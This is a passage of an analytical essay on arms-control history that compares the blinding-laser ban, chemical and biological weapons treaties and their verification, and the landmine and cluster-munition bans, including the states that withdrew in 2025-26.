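The protocol has no inspections, and it probably did not need them, because states had little to gain by cheating. Because the weapon had little value, it also mattered less how many states had it. Lasers are common, and many states could have built a crude blinding weapon, but a few holdouts would hardly force everyone else to rearm.

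Finally, most people fear losing their sight more than any other sense, and governments would have had to support blinded veterans for life.

So many conditions favored the ban that we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Low military value made a ban possible, but getting one also took considerable political work. Blinding was just as horrible in the 1970s, and substitutes already existed, but the Swedish proposal failed. By 1995 the campaign had made governments take the weapon seriously, the United States had changed its position, and negotiators had found wording that protected other lasers. The end of the Cold War may also have helped.

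### Whether the ban is a precedent

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof thinks it is a poor model. The effects of blinding lasers were predictable and limited, so states knew exactly what they were giving up in 1995, and they had other means of doing the same job. When a weapon is uniquely effective and nobody yet knows all its uses, she expects states to fail to ban it, as they did with the crossbow and the submarine.

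Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed war, but argues that the revolutionary potential of autonomous weapons makes an early ban more urgent. That potential is a reason to want a ban, but Crootof asked whether states would agree to one, and it also gives them a reason to refuse.

Scholars who compared explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers argued in 2025 that limiting a weapon early has drawbacks, because there are no victims to shock the public and nobody can be sure how the technology will develop. But governments are also unsure how useful the weapon will be, and some may support a limit because they expect a rival to benefit more. A weapon's high expected value can therefore increase support for a ban as well as opposition to it. Several of Britain's competitors probably backed the ban on expanding bullets because they expected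 Britain to benefit more from using them.

These scholars also argue that early rules serve as templates even when they fail. Lawyers and diplomats first objected to explosive bullets, then extended that objection to expanding bullets and later to fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Later negotiators could also work from the early rules on bombing from the air, even though those rules did not protect cities in either world war.

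The bullet case supports this well, but the general claim is hard to test, because supporters can describe any failed rule as groundwork for a success that has not happened yet. It is also little help if the first failure does damage that no later rule can undo. And the successful templates covered weapons whose main purpose other bullets could serve, so they do little to weaken Crootof's point about uniquely useful weapons. But she does not conclude that such weapons must go unregulated. States may accept limits on a weapon they refuse to ban, as they have with nuclear weapons.

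States have not yet followed the laser precedent for autonomous weapons, even within the same convention. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the convention's review conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations on these weapons after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

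## Chemical and biological weapons

Unlike blinding lasers, gas was used on a large scale before states gave it up. Armies fired it in millions of shells in the First World War, and the United States and Russia still had tens of thousands of tonnes when they agreed in 1993 to destroy it all. A 1925 treaty outlawed the use of both chemical weapons, which poison people, and biological weapons, which spread disease. States later wrote a separate treaty for each, and only the chemical one has inspectors. Comparing the two gives some idea of what inspections add, because both kinds of weapon carry a similar stigma and have limited value to a modern army.

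### From The Hague to Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed one. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. The United States refused to sign. Watts quotes its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, as objecting that people always called new weapons barbarous and then adopted them.

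The first gas used in the First World War was tear gas. French police had already used tear gas grenades to catch a gang of bank robbers, and in August 1914 French troops tried them in the open, where the gas blew away. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of an irritant at the British, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the enemy. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and many others fled, leaving a gap in the line. The Germans failed to exploit it, partly because their soldiers were reluctant to walk into the gas.

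Britain and France protested that this broke the Hague declaration. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that its soldiers had used canisters. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, this was technically correct, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without hurting anyone. A few months later the British released chlorine from canisters at Loos, and some of it blew back over British trenches. Both sides then switched to shells, which depended less on the wind, and stopped pretending to follow the declaration. By the end of the war they had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and it caused few deaths among troops with protective gear.

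The loophole gave Germany a legal argument, but closing it would probably not have kept gas out of the war. By the spring of 1915 both sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and neither knew yet how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. Mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have increased that fear.

### How gas came to seem worse than other weapons

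Soldiers who had lived through gas attacks were horrified by them, but after the war some experts and politicians denied that gas was any worse than shrapnel. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought gas was as sporting as the machine gun. Senator David Reed told the US Senate that blinding enemies for an hour was kinder than bayoneting them or blowing them up.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and proposed a complete ban on using it first. Price and Tannenwald think he would have settled for less if anyone had strongly objected. Nobody did, because the ban seemed neither new nor important. The Hague declaration and the Treaty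 of Versailles already contained similar clauses, and the new ban still let states prepare for gas warfare.

France never ratified the resulting treaty, so it did not take effect. But negotiators reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids using gas and, for the first time, bacteriological weapons in war. The protocol allows states to make and store both.

Supporters of gas helped to frighten the public. In Britain and the United States, the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the chemical warfare departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas could do. Their opponents repeated the same claims to argue for a ban. Price and Tannenwald find this fear especially odd because soldiers could defend themselves against gas better than against any other recent offensive weapon.

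They conclude that the taboo owes a lot to luck. Each ban cited earlier ones, so even a declaration that had failed completely in 1915 made later bans look like settled law. But the campaigners could also draw on an older aversion to poison. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in 1675 not to use poisoned bullets against each other, and the Union army's code of conduct in the American Civil War prohibited only one weapon, poison. This aversion may be why a ban on gas seemed natural to people who accepted high explosives.

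### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 not to use gas first. Each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, as did the United States and the Soviet Union, and a gas war was widely expected. Apart from a few isolated incidents, neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, so moral objections cannot explain why its army did not use it in battle.

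Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint to fear of retaliation and the low military value of gas. Britain, for example, planned to use gas if Germany invaded, but mainly against ports the Germans had captured, where the dockworkers would have no protection. Planners expected explosive bombs to work better on the landing beaches. Both sides knew that gas would gain them little once the enemy used it too.

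Price and Tannenwald object that governments also had reason to fear retaliation if they bombed cities or sank merchant ships, yet they did both. Fear of retaliation therefore does not explain why they treated gas differently.

One possible answer, from Legro (1994) in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, is that a limit tends to last if the forbidden weapon does not suit the armed forces' beliefs about the right way to fight. The British air force believed in bombing and the German navy believed in attacking trade, but neither country's army had much enthusiasm for gas. British officers remembered it as a weapon that complicated the battlefield and let civilian chemists interfere. The British air force did not want its bombers to carry gas instead of explosives. German commanders planned fast armoured advances, and gas would have clogged their supply lines.

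Legro tests this by looking at accidents and small violations, which could easily have led to a gas war:

- In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and caused several German deaths and injuries. The German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the Germans decided that the evidence was too weak and ignored the reports.
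- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in Bari harbour that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died at Bari, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated air and water. The Allies tried to cover it up.
- At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

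These incidents are good evidence that both sides wanted the limit to last, but weaker evidence of their reasons. In 1942 the British army thought it best to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because a British reply might lead to gas attacks on India. That looks like ordinary fear of retaliation. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, responds that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. But he also gives more practical reasons for Germany's restraint. Germany could not yet deliver many of its latest agents and was short of raw materials, and its armed forces feared Allied retaliation.

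Price and Tannenwald reply that an army's lack of interest in gas also needs explaining, and that legal and moral opposition helped keep gas from becoming a normal weapon. Their best example is the war in the Pacific. Japan posed no threat of retaliating against the United States with gas, and gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. The Americans used flame-throwers instead, which were hardly more humane. But the United States considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan. Japan surrendered first, so we don't know whether the taboo would have held.

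The explanations mostly complement each other. Stigma discouraged armies from adopting gas, armies that had not adopted it saw less to gain from using it, and the prospect of retaliation made even that gain doubtful. Scharre and Lamberth probably overstate how certain everyone was that gas would not help. After tests in December 1939, British officials called gas "a potential weapon of great value", and the head of German chemical warfare thought a surprise attack would give the attacker an advantage.

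### Why the rule was "no gas"

These explanations do not show why armies gave up gas completely instead of limiting its use. Schelling argues that a tacit limit needs a rule as simple as "no gas". He adds that enemies may respect a rule because, if they break it, they may not find a new one in time to stop the war from spreading. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he says that the Geneva Protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, under threat of retaliation, but does not itself explain the restraint.

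The First World War fits his argument. Armies went from tear gas grenades to chlorine in eight months, with no obvious place to stop. The Second World War is more complicated, since the rule survived several small breaches. The rule's simplicity probably helped. If Allied and German troops at Anzio had been allowed some gas, the German commander would have had to work out whether the cloud was within the limit, and whether the next one would be. Under a rule of "no gas", he only had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

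But the rule was never universal. Japan used gas in China while the European armies kept theirs in storage. In practice the rule was closer to a ban on using gas against an enemy who could retaliate with it.

### Victims who could not reply

The clearest support for reciprocity comes from wars in which one side had gas and the other had little or none.

| Conflict | Main user | Could the victim reply in kind? | The user's public position |
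|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No | Said Ethiopia was not a civilised nation |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan | No | Kept its use secret |
| Iran–Iraq War, 1980s | Iraq | Barely, at first | Did not admit it until the last year of the war |
| Syria, from 2012 | Assad government | No | Denied it |

Italy, Iraq and Syria had all joined the Geneva Protocol before they used gas. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas in the Iran–Iraq War, but the evidence that Iran did is much weaker.

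Fear of retaliation predicts this pattern well. So does military value, since gas is far more useful against people without masks, and those who have no gas usually have no masks either. We can't use these cases to tell the two explanations apart. They also provide little evidence for or against Legro's explanation, because he studied Britain and Germany.

The taboo did not protect these victims, and governments sometimes used it to justify attacking them. The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars with each other, and joining such agreements was a mark of a "civilised" nation. Italy used the same idea to justify attacking Ethiopia. In July 1988, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas and told his critics that they lived on a civilised and peaceful continent.

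Price and Tannenwald still think the taboo grew stronger over time. In 1915 Germany openly argued that gas was no crueller than artillery, whereas Iraq said it supported the general rule against gas but claimed a right to break it to defend its territory. This is evidence that the stigma had grown, but the stigma had changed what governments said about gas more than whether they used it against people who couldn't retaliate.

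The same argument came up again after a gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed many civilians in August 2013. Price (2013) argued that the reaction was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, many governments and much of the public were outraged, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists facts that count against this view. The United States, France and Britain did not carry out the air strikes they had discussed, the UN Security Council could not agree on how to decide who was responsible, and prosecutions seemed unlikely. Assad's forces also used gas after Syria joined. Price was right that governments still treated gas as indefensible, but he was too hopeful if he expected this to stop a government fighting for survival.

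### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Its members fund an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, even if the treaty does not list it. A city can use chlorine to treat its water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a bomb. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit its claimed peaceful purpose. This definition rules out Germany's argument about canisters and covers chemicals not yet invented.

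Tear gas gets special treatment. Police may use it to control riots, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

Inspectors cannot see what a government intends, so the convention also sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | Peaceful uses | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
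| 2 | Some, on a small scale | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations and routine inspections above set quantities |
| 3 | Many, on a large scale | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | Declarations and lighter inspections above higher quantities |

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons, their former weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle more than a set amount of the chemicals the treaty covers. OPCW inspectors visit these sites to check the declarations.

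This leaves the problem of undeclared sites. A member that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three-quarters of its members. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and limit where inspectors go, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show it is complying. Negotiators wanted these rules to ease the transparency–security trade-off, but it is hard to say whether they succeeded because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

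The convention has done much better with declared weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Russia had the largest, at 39,967 tonnes (Hart, *Celebrating a milestone*). The United States destroyed the last declared munition in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes. The OPCW then had 193 member states, and four countries were outside it (OPCW, 2023). An earlier Business Recorder report named the four as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

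These figures cover only the weapons that states declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members of the convention responded by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

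### Syria and Ukraine

After Syria joined the convention, it handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which the United States destroyed on a navy ship. But OPCW investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for at least five attacks with sarin or chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights.

Inspectors had removed most of the chemical arsenal that Assad admitted to, but some of the rest came to light only after he fell in December 2024 and the new government began to help them find it. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council agreed by consensus to restore Syria's rights, according to Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities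 for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reports that Syria announced in November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification.

The accusations in Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS, a common tear gas, in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). A laboratory can identify the gas but not the person who released it. Ukraine therefore investigated one 2024 attack itself, with help from the OPCW, and blamed Russian troops in a November 2026 report. The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). Russia's envoy claimed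 that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Russia, in turn, claims that Ukrainian forces twice used munitions filled with chloropicrin, a choking agent, in 2026, according to Aleshin's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (2026).

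Tear gas is a weak point in the rule against gas. Police forces use it legally, so any army can get it, and soldiers may not think of it as a chemical weapon. It is also useful in trench warfare because it can drive soldiers out of cover and into the line of fire. The First World War escalated from tear gas to mass killing with gas, which is a reason to take even tear gas seriously, although the war in Ukraine has not so far escalated in the same way.

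### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. Officials had judged these weapons to be of little military use, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, but the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not need another way to kill people on that scale. Poorer states might have found germs a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, so the United States also stood to gain if nobody had biological weapons.

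Three years later, states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention. It bans developing, making or storing germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Like the chemical treaty, it defines the weapon by purpose, but it has no schedules and no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and the United States could accept a treaty without them because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons.

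The Soviet Union signed the convention while it was building a new biological weapons programme, which continued in secret into the 1990s, as Scharre and Lamberth note. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. By some estimates, the programme had around 60,000 staff at its height. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and one factory in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

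In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Some people who had worked in it later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise.

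Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to let each other visit suspicious sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the protocol would expose secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies without catching cheats.

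This is an almost pure case of the transparency–security trade-off, as Vaynman and Volpe would expect of a technology in their dead zone. Even a fairly open government may have something to hide. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called this defensive research, which the convention allows, but an inspector who found such a bomb in another country might reasonably have concluded that the research was offensive.

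Members returned to the question in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda. The convention still had no inspectors in 2026. The group can continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

### What cheating did and did not destroy

The Soviet programme was one of the largest known violations of any arms treaty, but the convention survived it. The United States did not go back to making biological weapons, even after it learned how much the Soviet Union had hidden. American nuclear weapons already threatened the Soviet Union with at least as much destruction as biological weapons could, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States had little to gain from arming. It kept to the convention even though it was bad at detecting cheating. The Soviet Union obviously saw more value in these weapons, so we can't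 assume that every state will judge a weapon in the same way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention survived Syria's cheating. The victims were mostly Syrians, and no other member needed chemical weapons to protect itself from Assad. Other governments could punish him by conventional means, as the United States did with air strikes in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018.

Soviet cheating on the biological weapons treaty made Russian promises about these weapons much less credible, and nobody outside Russia can be sure what happened to all of the old programme. By contrast, inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and were able to identify gaps in Syria's declarations. Nearly every country has joined both treaties, so inspections do not seem to have been necessary to get states to sign. They have mattered more for finding out whether members comply.

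The comparison is imperfect because germs are much harder to inspect for than gas. A state needs tonnes of a chemical agent to fight a war with it, but it can grow a new stock of bacteria from a small sample, using equipment found in ordinary vaccine factories. Biological inspectors might therefore have missed a great deal even if states had agreed to admit them. States could tolerate such failures under both treaties because those that complied could defend themselves with other weapons.

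## Landmines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines were standard equipment in armies around the world when most governments agreed in 1997 to give them up. Eleven years later, many of the same governments gave up cluster munitions too. Neither treaty has standing inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one. No state left either treaty until 2025. Since then, five countries that border Russia have withdrawn from the mine ban, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the ban on cluster munitions.

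### Leaving the consensus talks

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or trips a wire, whether that is an enemy soldier or a farmer twenty years later. The 1980 convention that later gained the laser protocol had a protocol on mines, but it only restricted how armies used them. According to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, few states supported the mine protocol and compliance was poor. In 1992 six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Unlike the campaigners against lasers, they could point to many thousands of victims.

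Members of the 1980 convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. When they revised the convention's protocol on mines in 1996, they agreed that mines should be detectable and that some types should destroy themselves after a set time, but they did not agree on a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated.

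The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a right to withdraw for countries that came under attack. The other countries refused and adopted the treaty without the United States. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, known as the Ottawa Convention or the Mine Ban Treaty. It took effect in March 1999.

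The ban on cluster munitions came about in much the same way as the ban on landmines. Israel fired as many as four million bomblets into Lebanon in 2006, and many failed to explode and stayed on the ground like mines. Members of the 1980 convention could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now want to take the same route.

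Supporters of a ban left the consensus talks and got a much stronger text, but the states with the largest stockpiles did not join. The supporters also had less reason to accept a compromise later. In 2011 the United States and other major producers proposed a weaker rule under the 1980 convention that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. American officials said it would cover more than two million of their own. About fifty states opposed it, and the talks collapsed. Opponents argued that the old munitions were close to retirement anyway and that the rule would make newer ones look legitimate. These objections are reasonable, but the proposal would have covered more American munitions than all the members of the 2008 convention have destroyed.

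### How useful mines are

Armies lay mines to slow an attack, protect a position or push enemy troops into the defenders' line of fire. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, for which a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, studied 26 conflicts since 1940. He found no case where anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. A minefield does little unless soldiers watch it and can fire on anyone trying to cross it. Armies also seldom marked and mapped their mines as their own manuals required, so the mines often killed their own troops. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the findings.

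The study helped the campaign because it gave defence ministries a military reason to agree to a ban. But its standard for military usefulness was whether mines could decide a war by themselves, and very few weapons can. A minefield that delays an attack for two days may be worth having even if the defender loses.

The war in Ukraine has reopened this argument. In 2023 deep Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Most of the vehicles hit anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention allows, but Russia had mixed in anti-personnel mines to stop Ukrainian engineers from clearing a path on foot. It is hard to say how much the anti-personnel mines added. *Landmines can no longer stop an enemy* (2025), by the aid group Humanity & Inclusion, still maintains that the harm they do far outweighs any temporary military advantage. That may be true when decades of civilian injuries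 are counted, but a government expecting an invasion may care more about the temporary advantage.

Cluster munitions are probably more useful than landmines. One cluster shell can hit troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, while an ordinary shell hits only one spot. When the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, it explained that ordinary shells were running short. But substitutes exist, such as a US Army rocket warhead that scatters tungsten pellets, which, unlike bomblets, cannot lie on the ground and explode later.

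### What the definitions leave out

The slogans were simple, but the legal definitions are not.

| Weapon | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mine that a person sets off by stepping on it or touching a wire | Banned | Meets the Ottawa definition |
| Mine that a soldier detonates by remote control | Allowed | The victim does not set it off |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Allowed | Designed for a vehicle to set off, even if it also explodes when someone tries to move it |
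| Bomb or shell that releases explosive submunitions of under 20 kg each | Banned, with exceptions | Meets the definition in the 2008 convention |
| Warhead that scatters metal pellets | Allowed | The pellets are not explosive |

As with blinding lasers, both definitions depend on what a weapon's designers meant it to do. Members of the Ottawa Convention still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person could set them off. The Russian MOB mine is even harder to classify because a soldier can detonate it on command, which the treaty permits, or fit it with a tripwire or seismic fuze, which it forbids. An inspector who found one in a warehouse could not tell which use the army intended.

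The 2008 convention exempts a munition with submunitions only if it passes all of five tests:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each one weighs more than 4 kg;
- each one can detect and attack a single target;
- each one has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each one also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Negotiators of the cluster munitions ban wanted to exempt weapons that neither cover a wide area nor leave many duds behind. A German artillery shell with two sensor-guided submunitions is exempt, but a shell with dozens of small bomblets is banned even if every bomblet can self-destruct. The Ottawa Convention on landmines is stricter and has no exemption for self-destructing mines, which the United States had wanted to keep.

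These details have mattered less than one might expect, because the mines and cluster munitions that have caused the most harm since 2022 are plainly of the banned kinds. Most of the governments using them never joined the treaties, so a clearer definition would not have stopped them.

### What members and non-members did

The campaigners, whose two coalitions have merged as ICBL-CMC, also track compliance. Member states have to report on their own stockpiles and can ask each other for explanations, but most of what outsiders know comes from the coalition's annual reports. The coalition wants the bans to succeed, though it publishes plenty of bad news about them.

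ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still have stocks. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and that no member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since joining. DanChurchAid notes that none of the convention's 112 members has a declared stockpile left.

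Casualties are a less reliable measure. The coalition recorded about 25 people killed or injured a day by mines and explosive remnants in 1999, and about nine a day in 2013. The total for 2025 was 6,929, or 19 a day, the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But these figures include home-made mines and unexploded shells, and some victims stepped on mines laid years before. Syria's casualties rose by more than half in 2025 to 1,602, largely because civilians were going home after the war, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, a better indicator of new use by armies, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

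Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than the year before, and 87 per cent of them were civilians, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026).

The major powers outside the treaties have behaved very differently. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, and in 2024 it cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the mine ban. China votes for that resolution but has never promised to stop making mines, although the coalition has no evidence that China is producing them now.

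For a long time the United States followed much of the Ottawa Convention without joining. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, made no new ones, and used them only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. This restraint was easy to undo because it rested on policies that each administration could change. President Biden announced transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, two years after promising not to export them. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world.

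American policy on cluster munitions is moving in the same direction. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). North Korea appears to have supplied cluster munitions to Russia.

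The stigma has some effect on governments outside the bans. ICBL-CMC (2025) reports that Israel and Cambodia, which have not joined the cluster convention, protested in 2025 that enemies had used cluster munitions against them. But a government can object to an enemy's use of a weapon and still want to keep its own.

### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first to leave, withdrawing from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. It argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out weapons that Russia was already using. Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban as well. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced plans to leave the mine ban too on 1 April.

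| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These governments had supported the mine ban until recently. All five had condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024, Finland joined a Nordic statement reaffirming its commitment to the treaty, and less than six months later it announced it would leave.

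The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had not been asking for mines. In January 2024 the Latvian armed forces advised against withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons could do the job as well or better, that mines worked poorly against mechanised infantry, and that minefields needed guarding around the clock. The Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. Finland's forces had written in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. Finland reviewed the question again in 2025, but its government did not publish the review.

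Politicians in the states that left may have wanted to send a signal to Russia and to their own voters, or they may have learned more from the fighting in Ukraine than the earlier assessments took into account. The treaty's exit clause probably mattered too. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the departing state is at war when the six months end, it remains a member until the war is over. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister gave nearly the same reason, saying that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare. The clause was meant to keep states from abandoning the ban when it was most needed, but it also encourages states that fear a war to leave early.

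Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Ukraine argued that it had joined in reliance on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion changed circumstances fundamentally enough to allow suspension. ICBL-CMC replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and was written with war in mind. It also claims that the rule about changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict. The second point seems weaker, because the article it cites from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only leaves open how war affects treaties.

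The other members did not accept Ukraine's argument. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At a meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension. They could not enforce this, and ICBL-CMC has found growing signs that Ukraine uses mines, though it has not established how many.

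Members were less critical of the five states that left legally. At least 22 expressed concern, but some delegations at the December meeting said they understood the security worries, and the final report expressed only "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

### Whether the stigma gave way

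These events may show that stigma lasts only until a state feels threatened. Geography supports this. Of the eight members of the mine ban that had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025, five have left and Ukraine has tried to suspend its membership. The other two are Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally. This reading is stronger because the generals saw little need for mines, which would mean that even a small or uncertain military benefit outweighed the stigma once governments feared an invasion.

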